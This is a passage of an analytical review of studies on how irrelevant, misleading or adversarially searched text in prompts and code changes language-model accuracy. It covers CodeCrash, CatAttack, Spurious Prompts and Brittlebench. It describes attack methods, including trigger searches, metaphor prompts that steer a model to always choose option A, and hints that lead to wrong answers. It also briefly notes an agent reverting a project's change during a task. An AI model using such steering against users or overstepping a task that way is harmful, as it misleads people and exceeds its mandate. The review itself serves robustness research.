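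### False comments do more harm than useless code

TREAT tests robustness only by asking models to predict a program's output, with alterations borrowed from an earlier benchmark. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered 1,279 short programs and had 17 models predict the results without reasoning first. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Alteration | Average loss |
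|---|---|
| Rewriting conditions in a more roundabout form | 1.6 |
| Replacing names with meaningless ones | 4.6 |
| Adding useless code | 6.5 |
| All three together | 14.0 |
| Adding comments that misdescribe the code | 13.5 |
| Adding print statements that misdescribe the code | 13.3 |
| Adding a comment with a wrong answer | 11.1 |

The useless code included branches that never run, functions that nothing calls, and variables that share a name with one the program uses. Misleading comments lowered accuracy about twice as much as this code did. The difference may not be entirely because the comments were false, since they were also in English while the useless additions were code. Testing comments that are true but useless, like the one about Ana, would separate these two explanations, but neither CodeCrash nor TREAT includes any.

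A second experiment in CodeCrash suggests that the content of the comments matters more than their presence. The models had to find an input that would produce a given result. Misleading comments now raised the average score by 4% of its original value. Several inputs can be correct, so a comment that dismisses part of the program can lead a model to a shortcut that happens to work. Comments with a wrong answer still lowered the score by 20%.

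TREAT repeated the output-prediction test on 16 models with problems from two programming websites. The table gives the original accuracy of five models, then the relative change in percent, on average and for each alteration. "Structure" combines new names, rewritten conditions and useless code.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average change | False comments | False print statements | Wrong answer in a comment | Structure |
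|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −7.1 | −7.6 | −8.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −12.3 | −27.6 | −10.8 | −8.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | −20.7 | −21.1 | −28.3 | −21.1 | −12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6 | −28.3 | −31.1 | −27.2 | −33.8 | −21.2 |
| All 16 models | 81.5 | −14.1 | −16.0 | −16.5 | −14.4 | −9.5 |

These changes are relative, so GPT-4o's average loss of 20.7% is about 15 percentage points. The scores are consistent with a test of 208 problems, so GPT-5's result changed by at most one problem. False print statements and false comments lowered scores the most on average. Gao and colleagues give the loss from comments as 20.0% in their discussion, but their results for the 16 models average 16.0%.

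### Reasoning usually helps, but not always

The first three models in the table reasoned before answering and the other two did not. Across TREAT, the seven reasoning models lost an average of 4.6% and the nine others lost 21.5%. No model was tested both with and without reasoning, so the gap could also exist because the reasoning models were better overall.

CodeCrash provides a fairer comparison because it tested the same 17 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the relative loss in accuracy from 24% to 15% for misleading comments, and from 20% to 6% for comments containing wrong answers. For misleading print statements, the loss fell only from 24% to 20%. Print statements are part of what a program does, so the models worked through them with the rest of the code and often treated their messages as true.

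Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore misleading comments in code helped little unless the model also reasoned step by step. On the 479 harder programs in CodeCrash, the comments lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7% when it answered directly, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, the comments lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%.

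Wrong answers in comments hurt o3-mini more when it reasoned at greater length. On the same 479 programs, they lowered its accuracy by 20 points at low reasoning effort and by 28 points at high effort. At high effort, they also increased its average response from 1,084 tokens to 3,767. DeepSeek-R1's responses nearly tripled in length, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens on four of the programs. In the case that the team examined, it found the right answer early, doubted it because of the comment, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

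The structural alterations, which contained no false statements, lowered o3-mini's accuracy by only 0.2 points at high effort, although its responses became 2.4 times as long. Its large losses therefore came from the conflict between the comment and the code. Perhaps o3-mini treated the comment as the user's statement of the right result, but the experiment does not test this.

The evidence on writing programs is more mixed. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) altered task descriptions in seven ways and compared models that wrote only code with models that first wrote a plan in pseudocode. The table shows the average size of the change in score, as a percentage of the original score, for two small open models.

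| Change to the description | Code only | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capital letters | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Letters replaced | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Synonyms added | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 16.3 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| Word endings changed, such as "returns" to "returned" | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Translated into another language and back | 10.3 | 6.4 |

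(The published figure for replaced words with a plan, 8028, is a misprint, so the table gives the range that its rank implies.)

Writing a plan first made the models less robust to typos and changed word endings but more robust to rewording. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan depends on the wording of the description, so changes to that wording can affect the code. In one scheduling task, random capitals led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to simulate the schedule step by step instead of using a sorted queue.

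The figures ignore the direction of each change, so chance alone makes them positive, as it does with instability. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder solved only about 22 of the 298 problems on the first attempt, so a single problem changed its score by about 4.5% in relative terms. Apart from the added synonyms, the alterations changed the existing text instead of adding to it, so they provide little evidence about the effect of irrelevant additions.

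Jo and colleagues replaced one keyword with a synonym in each of 750 problems that GPT-4o had already solved, and GPT-4o then solved 93% of them. Because the test included only problems it had already solved, luck probably explains some of the loss, as with GSM-IC.

### Coding agents in altered projects

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. Agents read far more text than the models in CodeCrash, and much of it is irrelevant to the task.

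*A Jagged Frontier* is the most careful test of how irrelevant text affects coding agents. Mahmud and colleagues took 54 real bug reports from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each report, they made 20 altered copies of the project, applying three of 14 kinds of alteration at random places. Some alterations rewrote working code, while others added dead code. The most troublesome additions were decoys, unused strings or methods containing words from the bug report, which turn up when the agent searches for those words. They ran each agent once on every altered copy and 20 times on the original.

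The team tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in two scaffolds on both benchmarks, for a total of 16 combinations. The success rate fell in 13 of them. Six of these drops were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The team had chosen tasks that Opus could solve, but they reran the original versions 20 times, so a lucky first success could not have caused the drop.

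No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other. Cost rose more consistently than the failure rate. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in the altered projects, with an increase in all eight combinations.

Records of individual runs show how the alterations caused trouble. Opus searched one project for a term from the bug report and got results full of decoys. Kimi K2.5 attributed a failed test to a harmless string that the researchers had split in two, and submitted its faulty fix. MiniMax M2.5 found in a project's history that the latest change had made the code strange, and reverted that change.

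Each copy combined several kinds of changes, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from irrelevant text. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes a tool that could help, because it can add loops, conditions, functions and comments to hacking challenges separately or together.

Agents lose much more when useful information becomes harder to find. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid the links between files behind chains of intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, and put fake copies next to the file that needed editing. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. Only the fake copies were irrelevant text, so this result is mostly about finding useful information rather than ignoring irrelevant text.

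A very small change could make older models fail. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested five small models trained to repair Java programs. Adding a line that prints "log" changed the models' success rates by −10% to +2% of their original values. Wrapping part of the code in an error handler lowered them by 10% to 43%. But the handler in the paper's published example is empty, so it would hide any error in the code it wraps, and a reader could reasonably consider that a change to the program.

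### Nonsense in coding prompts

There is very little evidence on how pure nonsense affects accuracy on coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues put pseudo-words before exam and factual questions, not before programming tasks. The experiment with Shakespeare's plays included programming problems, but the plays are meaningful text.

The closest test is in *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), which examined whether comments placed before the code help a model write it. Correct comments about the problem helped. Random text of the same length lowered pass@1 by 17.9% on average, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. The difference was statistically significant, which suggests that the models partly followed the unrelated comments and that the extra length does not explain the whole drop.

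Both losses are large compared with the effect of pseudo-words on average accuracy in exam questions, probably because of where the text was placed. It stood where a plan for the program would normally go, so a model would be more likely to act on it than on nonsense at the start of a conversation. Repeating the pseudo-word experiment with programming problems could show whether nonsense at the start also reduces accuracy on code.

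## Searches for irrelevant text with a large effect

The experiments above mostly used text that researchers wrote by hand or drew at random. In a prompt search, a program tries many candidate additions, scores the model's answers with each, and keeps the one with the largest effect. Researchers have used these searches to raise or lower accuracy. Some reported effects are large, but a search also tends to select text that scored well or badly by chance, and text that is not really irrelevant.

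*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for short strings of words that cause errors when added to any input. The researchers ran the search on a simple reading-comprehension model, and the strings it found also caused errors in models with different designs.

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) compared random words with strings found by a search. On six text-classification tasks, three random words caused errors 12% of the time on average. Three-word strings from a search caused errors 29% or 36% of the time, depending on the search method.

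A search therefore shows how large an effect irrelevant text can have, rather than how large the effect usually is. Suppose that one addition in a thousand lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and the rest do nothing. The average effect is 0.02 points, too small for a user to notice, but a search through 1,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of including a harmful one. The worst addition matters to an attacker, but ordinary additions are more relevant to somebody who pastes a web page into a prompt.

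### The best of many candidates looks good by luck

Suppose an experimenter tests 96 system prompts, with 100 questions per prompt, on a model that answers half of all questions correctly, and none of the prompts has any effect. The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The best of the 96 scores is, on average, about 2.49 standard deviations, or 12 points, above the true value. The experimenter would therefore find a prompt that seems to raise accuracy from 50% to about 62%.

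The table shows how many points luck adds to the best score, on average, for a model with a true accuracy of 50%.

| Useless candidates | 50 questions each | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 96 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 16 | 5 |

These figures treat every answer as a separate coin toss. In practice, a model answers some questions the same way whatever the prompt, so scores vary less by chance. If only 40 of the 100 answers can change, the best of 96 useless prompts looks about 8 points better instead of 12.

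A held-out test corrects this. The experimenter picks the best-scoring prompt on one set of questions and then measures its accuracy on a separate set. Good luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so a useless prompt will again score 50% on average. A single held-out score is still noisy. With 100 questions, it will differ from the true accuracy by 10 points or more about one time in 20.

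A well-known result shows why the second set matters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three open models write and improve their own system prompts for GSM8K. For Llama 2 70B with 50 questions, the search produced a prompt about plotting a starship's course through turbulence, with a captain's log to open the answer. Battle and Gollapudi remarked that an affinity for Star Trek can apparently improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

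They also tested 60 combinations of hand-written phrases, such as "This will be fun!". The table compares the best-performing prompts, all used with step-by-step reasoning.

| System prompt | The 50 questions used in the search | 50 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 44% | 68% |
| Star Trek prompt | 66% | 52% |

The hand-written prompt in the table was the best of the 60 on the "other" questions. Each winner therefore led on the questions used to select it and trailed on the rest. On questions the search had not used, the model got four fewer right with the Star Trek prompt than with no system prompt. That gap is too small to show that the prompt does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

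Using more questions in the search reduced the problem. For Mistral 7B, the gap between the two sets shrank from 40 points with 10 questions to 4 points with 100.

### How a search for unrelated prompts works

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, ran a search with a proper held-out test. They wanted system prompts that have nothing to do with a task but still change how well a model does it. The search has six steps:

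1. The team divides a benchmark into questions for searching, for validation and for the final test.
2. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 system prompts. Its instructions forbid any mention of the task and suggest themes such as rituals, sealed rooms and night watches. Each prompt must still tell the model to answer the user's question and to finish with the answer in a fixed format.
3. A filter rejects prompts that contain forbidden words. For mathematics, these include "number", "equation" and "calculate".
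4. The target model answers a batch of search questions with each remaining prompt, and the program ranks the prompts by accuracy.
5. The generator receives the best five and writes 24 variations, which the program filters and scores on mostly new questions. The program repeats this step until there have been three rounds of variations, so the search covers 24 + 3 × 24 = 96 candidates.
6. The target model answers the validation questions with the best few candidates. The winner goes on to the test.

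One winning prompt for GSM8K describes an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol is left. It tells the model to keep its words "minimal and heavy" and to end with that symbol.

The amount of luck in the calculation above is realistic for this search. About 358 GPQA questions had to cover all the scoring rounds and the validation, so each candidate's score was based on perhaps a hundred questions. But that luck inflates only the search scores, and the team reports the test scores.

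### Results for four models

The team tested four models on GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MedQA (medical exams), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MuSR (murder mysteries). They compared the winning texts with seven general-purpose prompts, including zero-shot chain-of-thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples. They also compared them with prompts from PromptWizard, a program that searches for good prompts, which can mention the task.

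The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent. The last column shows the results of a search for one unrelated prompt per model that would work on every benchmark.

| Model | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts | One unrelated prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
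| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

Only the largest model did clearly better with unrelated prompts than with any alternative. The two smallest models did slightly better with a general-purpose prompt, and Olmo did about as well with PromptWizard as with unrelated prompts.

Some of the tests are small. The scores are consistent with 50 questions for MuSR, 90 for GPQA and 100 for MATH500, so one MuSR question is worth two points. The published margins of error come from repeated runs on the same questions, so they don't include how much the scores would vary with a different set of questions. Over all seven benchmarks, that variation would typically change the difference between two averages by about two points. The 27B model's leads of 5.2 points over PromptWizard and 13.4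 over zero-shot chain-of-thought are therefore probably real, but the small differences in the other models may not be.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the generator. When a 4B model wrote the candidates, the 27B model scored 79.3% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% with the original generator and 83.1% with zero-shot chain-of-thought.

### Short answers may explain much of the gain

The 27B model's baseline scores are very low. It got 41.9% on MMLU-Pro with zero-shot chain-of-thought, whereas its developer, Qwen, reports 86.1%. With the unrelated prompt it got 67.1%, still 19 points below Qwen's figure.

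A likely cause is the experiment's limit of 256 tokens per reply. When Rodionov and colleagues let a related model, Qwen3-32B, reason freely on MATH500, it wrote about 800 tokens before its first candidate answer. A model that has to think step by step will often reach a 256-token limit before it answers, as the "drugged" model did in Doudkin's experiment. If so, a prompt that makes the model reply briefly would raise its score whether the prompt was about scrolls, tiles or neither.

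The winning prompts support this explanation. The 27B model's single prompt for all benchmarks tells the model to strip out all context and justification and return only the option label or the value. This plain instruction about how to answer, with no ritual or story, did as well on average as the seven separate prompts.

The table shows the 27B model's accuracy on each benchmark, in percent.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Unrelated prompt | One unrelated prompt for all |
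|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 41.9 | 67.1 | 61.9 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| MedQA | 73.5 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| MATH500 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| MuSR | 58.0 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| GSM8K | 83.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.5 |

The largest gains in accuracy were on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, whose hard questions tend to lead to long explanations. Accuracy did not improve on OpenBookQA, where the questions need little reasoning and the token limit would rarely matter.

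The winning MATH500 prompt for the 27B model fits the pattern less well. It asks the model to play a scribe and to describe the scratch of the quill and the smell of the ink. It does not ask for a short answer, yet the model scored 13 points higher with it than with zero-shot chain-of-thought. This is the study's best candidate for an irrelevant prompt that really helps, although with 100 questions, part of that gap could be luck.

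If truncated replies explain the advantage, raising the token limit should remove most of it. A baseline prompt that says "Give only the final answer" would be an equally useful test.

### Are the prompts really unrelated to the task?

Batorski and colleagues checked this by converting each prompt and task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how similar the lists were. The winning prompts were about as dissimilar to the tasks as random text, such as a request for a note on restoring a lighthouse lens. However, this check mostly detects whether a prompt and a task share a topic. For example, an instruction to reply with one letter can help with a medical exam even though it isn't about medicine.

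Several winning prompts also describe the task indirectly. The 27B model's GPQA prompt is about sorting four tiles, of which only one fits an empty slot. Olmo's is about a lighthouse keeper who inspects lenses, ignores the cloudy ones and keeps the clear one. Both recognisably resemble a multiple-choice question, and the lighthouse prompt also suggests eliminating the bad options. The word filter could not catch these descriptions because it checked only for forbidden words.

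The team then tried to remove the meaning by having the generator write prompts in which at least 65% of the tokens were gibberish, with at most about 20 ordinary English words before the rule about the answer format. The table compares these with the story prompts on GPQA, in percent. The last three columns come from a separate search, which aimed to make the model always choose option A.

| Model | Accuracy: best general-purpose prompt | Accuracy: story | Accuracy: gibberish | Option A: direct command | Option A: story | Option A: gibberish |
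|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 51.1 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0 | 31.9 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 34.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 92.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

(For Llama and Olmo, the paper's own version of this comparison gives lower baselines, 28.9 and 25.6. The table uses the highest baseline scores from its main results.)

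The gibberish prompts helped the 27B model's accuracy as much as the stories did, so the stories themselves apparently contributed nothing. The improvement more likely came from the English that remained in the gibberish. The team's published example includes the phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "One char". By contrast, the pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used contained no instructions and hardly changed the best model's average accuracy.

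### Steering a model with a disguised instruction

Some of the study's largest effects were on how often models chose option A. With a story prompt, the 27B model chose it for 99.7% of GPQA questions, 99.0% of MMLU-Pro questions and 99.9% of OpenBookQA questions. With the direct command "Always pick the first answer", it chose option A 89% to 92% of the time. On OpenBookQA, Olmo chose option A 24% of the time after the command and 74% after a story.

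These stories, however, hint at which option to choose, so they are not irrelevant. The team told the generator that the goal was to make the model always choose option A, and suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". One resulting prompt describes a cave where only the first breath forms a cloud, and adds that when options appear, the first is the only one present. A person would also understand this as a hint to choose the first option. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction hidden in a metaphor, sometimes more reliably than a plain command, but it provides little evidence about the effect of irrelevant text.

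The search for prompts that cause wrong answers had a similar design. The generator's instructions included a suggestion to treat the most likely answer as a trap, and one prompt contains an instruction to choose the option that "feels like a mistake". With such prompts, the 27B model got 72.2% of GPQA questions wrong. Random guessing among four options would get 75% wrong, so the prompts may have ruined the model's reasoning without steering it towards wrong answers.

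Metaphors worked much less well for properties of numbers. The team searched for prompts that would make the models answer GSM8K problems with a prime number, an even number or a number below 10. The 27B model gave a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to directly, but 15.4% of the time with a prompt about a single object that cannot be split. For numbers below 10, the figures were 78.0% with a direct instruction and 18.3% with a metaphor.

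### Prompts from one model on another

Batorski and colleagues also tried the prompts they had found for Olmo on the two smaller models. They report that the prompts transfer poorly and conclude that each exploits a peculiar interaction between one model and one benchmark.

The losses varied a lot. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% on GSM8K with Olmo's GSM8K prompt, compared with 53.2% with its own. But the two smaller models scored only about two points lower on MedQA with Olmo's MedQA prompt than with their own.

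Moving a prompt to another benchmark could lower accuracy much more. Olmo's accuracy on GSM8K was 89.7% with the GSM8K prompt, 84.8% with the MATH500 prompt and 14.2% with the MedQA prompt. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 0.1% on GSM8K with the MedQA prompt. A score that low suggests a format mismatch, since prompts for multiple-choice tests tell the model to answer with a letter and GSM8K needs a number. The 27B model's single prompt allowed both kinds of answer and worked on all seven benchmarks.

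### Additions that make reasoning models fail

Researchers have also searched for text that lowers accuracy. The best-known search is CatAttack, which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues describe in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025). Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query thousands of times, so the team searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested the text they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

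The search used the 1,618 problems that V3 solved from a set of 2,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, GPT-4o added text before or after the question, V3 answered, and a judge model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the added text, up to 20 times. V3 eventually failed on 574 of the 1,618 problems (35%).

Repeated attempts make that figure hard to interpret. A model that fails on a problem 2% of the time for no particular reason will fail at least once in 20 attempts with a probability of

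1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Additions that had no effect could therefore have appeared to succeed on a third of the problems. Asking V3 the same altered question several more times would show which failures were repeatable.

R1 failed on 114 of the 574 altered problems. The team then checked the alterations by hand and found that 60% kept the original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those cases. That leaves about 55 genuine failures. R1 also makes mistakes without any added text, and the problems V3 failed on are probably harder than average.

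### The right baseline for CatAttack

The team extracted three additions from these failures that could go with any problem: financial advice, cat trivia, and a question that suggests a number as the answer. They tested these additions on 225 problems with R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output. This is a better test than the first stage because the additions were fixed in advance and each model answered every version six times.

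The table gives error rates in percent, calculated from the published ratios assuming the ratios follow the order in which the paper introduces the additions. The last column shows how often a model would fail at least once in three independent attempts without any addition.

| Model | No addition | Advice | Trivia | Suggested number | Any of the three | Three attempts, no addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
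| DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Rajeev and colleagues emphasise that the error rate tripled. They compare how often a model failed with at least one of three additions to how often it failed in a single attempt without any. If failures were independent, three attempts without an addition would produce nearly the same increase. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, which would make the figure in the last column smaller, so the additions may still have had some effect.

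The results for single additions are a fairer guide, and range from no change to a doubling of errors. For R1, a doubling means three or four more errors per 225 problems. The paper's summary states that the trivia more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in its results the error rate with the trivia is 1.0 times the original rate for R1 and 1.24 times for the smaller model.

The suggested number, which had the largest effect on R1, isn't irrelevant by the definition used here, because it concerns the answer, much as a false comment concerns a program. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61 without the suggestion. With the suggestion added, R1 reached a contradiction and then gave the suggested number, on the grounds that the problem had hinted at it.

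### Longer answers

In the same example, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. The table shows how often responses exceeded 1.5, 2 and 4 times their original length after one of the additions.

| Response length | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original | 28.0% | 42.2% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Over 2 times | 16.2% | 32.5% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
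| Over 4 times | 4.8% | 15.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

These figures also need a baseline, because the length of a reasoning model's response varies between runs of the same prompt. Some responses would double in length without any added text, and others would halve. Comparing pairs of runs on the original problems would show how many. The smaller Qwen model's responses more than quadrupled in length 15% of the time, which seems a lot for chance alone, but we can't be sure without that baseline.

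A suggested answer may lengthen the reasoning because it gives the model something to check, like the distractors that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Later tests and stronger attacks

A later version of CatAttack used 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, some models became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer. The absolute change may still be small, since a rise in error rate from 0.5% to 4% is a 700% increase. Instructing the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Training some models on known additions made them more robust to those additions, but new ones still caused failures.

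Newer evidence supports the idea that reasoning does not always protect a model from irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. Pseudo-words did much less harm when models reasoned, possibly because a model can work a red herring into its argument but finds nothing to reason about in a pseudo-word.

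Searches that aim only for the largest effect have moved further from irrelevant text. *Seirênes* (2026) trained one model to write hints that lead another to wrong answers, and also tested the hints on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hints typically begin with a valid or familiar step and then add a false one, such as treating two equal angles in a figure as proof that the whole figure is symmetrical. Following such a hint means relying on a bad argument about the problem, which is a different failure from being distracted by a remark about cats.

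## Audits of prompt sensitivity across model families

An audit applies the same set of small prompt changes to many models and benchmarks so that they can be compared, whereas a prompt search is used to find the one addition that affects a particular model most. In audits, researchers have found that adding even a greeting or a row of quotation marks can change some answers. They disagree about how much such additions affect overall accuracy, partly because they score the answers differently.

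### Formats, greetings and tips

In an early audit, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. For example, they might put labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" in capitals, replace the colons, or change the spacing. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks, mostly with ten random formats per task. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B.

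Changing the format could also change which model looked better. If either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested prompt additions that are irrelevant in this report's sense, including greetings, thanks and promises of a tip. They tested four models on 11,000 questions across 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and answering questions about a passage. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models.

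| Addition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "Hello." | 42.9 | 63.3 | 78.0 |
| "Thank you." | 43.1 | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| A promised tip of $1 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| A promised tip of $1,000 | 47.8 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Promising a dollar raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the 70B model's by 3. None of these additions changed ChatGPT's accuracy much, but its individual answers did change. With a single space added at the start or end of the prompt, more than 500 of the 11,000 answers changed, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Some of those answers might have changed without the space, even though the team used temperature 0. In the later pseudo-word experiments, individual answers also changed while average accuracy stayed stable.

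The team also found that answers changed somewhat more often on questions that human annotators had disagreed about, although this disagreement explained only part of the pattern. In Cohen's (2024) article *To "Howdy," or Not to "Howdy," That Is the Question*, Salinas suggests that greetings may matter because they are common on some forums, such as Quora, so a greeting could make a model's answers more like the ones there. The team did not test this idea.

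### What Brittlebench changes

*Brittlebench*, the audit by Romanou and colleagues at Meta, covers more kinds of change and newer models. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They made 15 kinds of change to the prompts, in four groups:

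- Word-level changes include typos, missing common words such as "of", extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both the beginning and the end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrases the question with added explanation.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the question with different words, different grammar or no fixed rule.

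Only the padding, the personas and the emotional phrases are irrelevant additions. The other changes reword the question or add an explanation of it.

For each group of changes, the audit's main results give a "drop", which is the loss from the worst change in that group. The drop for word-level changes was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and 7.1 to 9.4 for the open models. The drop for paraphrasing was 5.7 points for GPT-5 and at most 1.2 for every other model.

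These figures overstate the typical loss. Claude's 1.9-point drop for padding, for example, came from quotation marks alone. Spaces raised its accuracy by 1.5 points and line breaks by 1.0, so the average effect of the three kinds of padding was a gain of 0.2 points.

Keeping the worst result also selects for random error, as a prompt search does. If none of the changes had an effect, the worst of three results would still average about 0.85 standard deviations below the true value, and the worst of six about 1.27. Chance alone would therefore make the drop larger for the word-level group, which has six changes, than for the other groups, which have three each.

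### Padding, personas and emotional phrases

The table shows how each irrelevant addition changed average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percentage points. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks | Persona | Emotional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −4.0 | −4.1 |
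| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | −4.6 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | −16.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | −7.2 | −3.9 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | −6.7 | −3.2 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | −10.5 | −6.3 | −8.1 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −3.3 | −14.8 | −2.5 |

The team ran each prompt only once, so small changes in the table may be due to chance. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran a full set of project management questions five times with each model and prompt, and the highest and lowest scores from identical runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. By that rough standard, most of the changes for Claude could be noise, but many of the losses from quotation marks are too large.

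Model size does not explain which models lose the most accuracy. Adding quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B much more than that of the smaller Qwen3 4B. Llama 3.1 70B lost more accuracy with every addition than the newer Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, though the audit did not test this.

GPT-5's losses from personas and emotional phrases are probably not specific to those additions. Ten of the 15 changes lowered its accuracy by about 3.6 to 5.7 points. One of the ten, extra spaces around punctuation, lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The three kinds of padding had almost no effect on GPT-5. Changes this different are unlikely to cause such similar losses on their own, so something else may have differed between the runs. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and the team warns that the results may understate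 what it can do.

When the prompt also contained solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% without additions, 16.2% with a persona, 12.8% with line breaks and 10.7% with quotation marks. Random guesses would score above 20%. The prompt told models to put the answer inside a particular tag, and the scoring program read only the text inside it. Many of the model's replies probably had no answer there, so the additions may have affected how the model formatted its answers more than whether it knew them.

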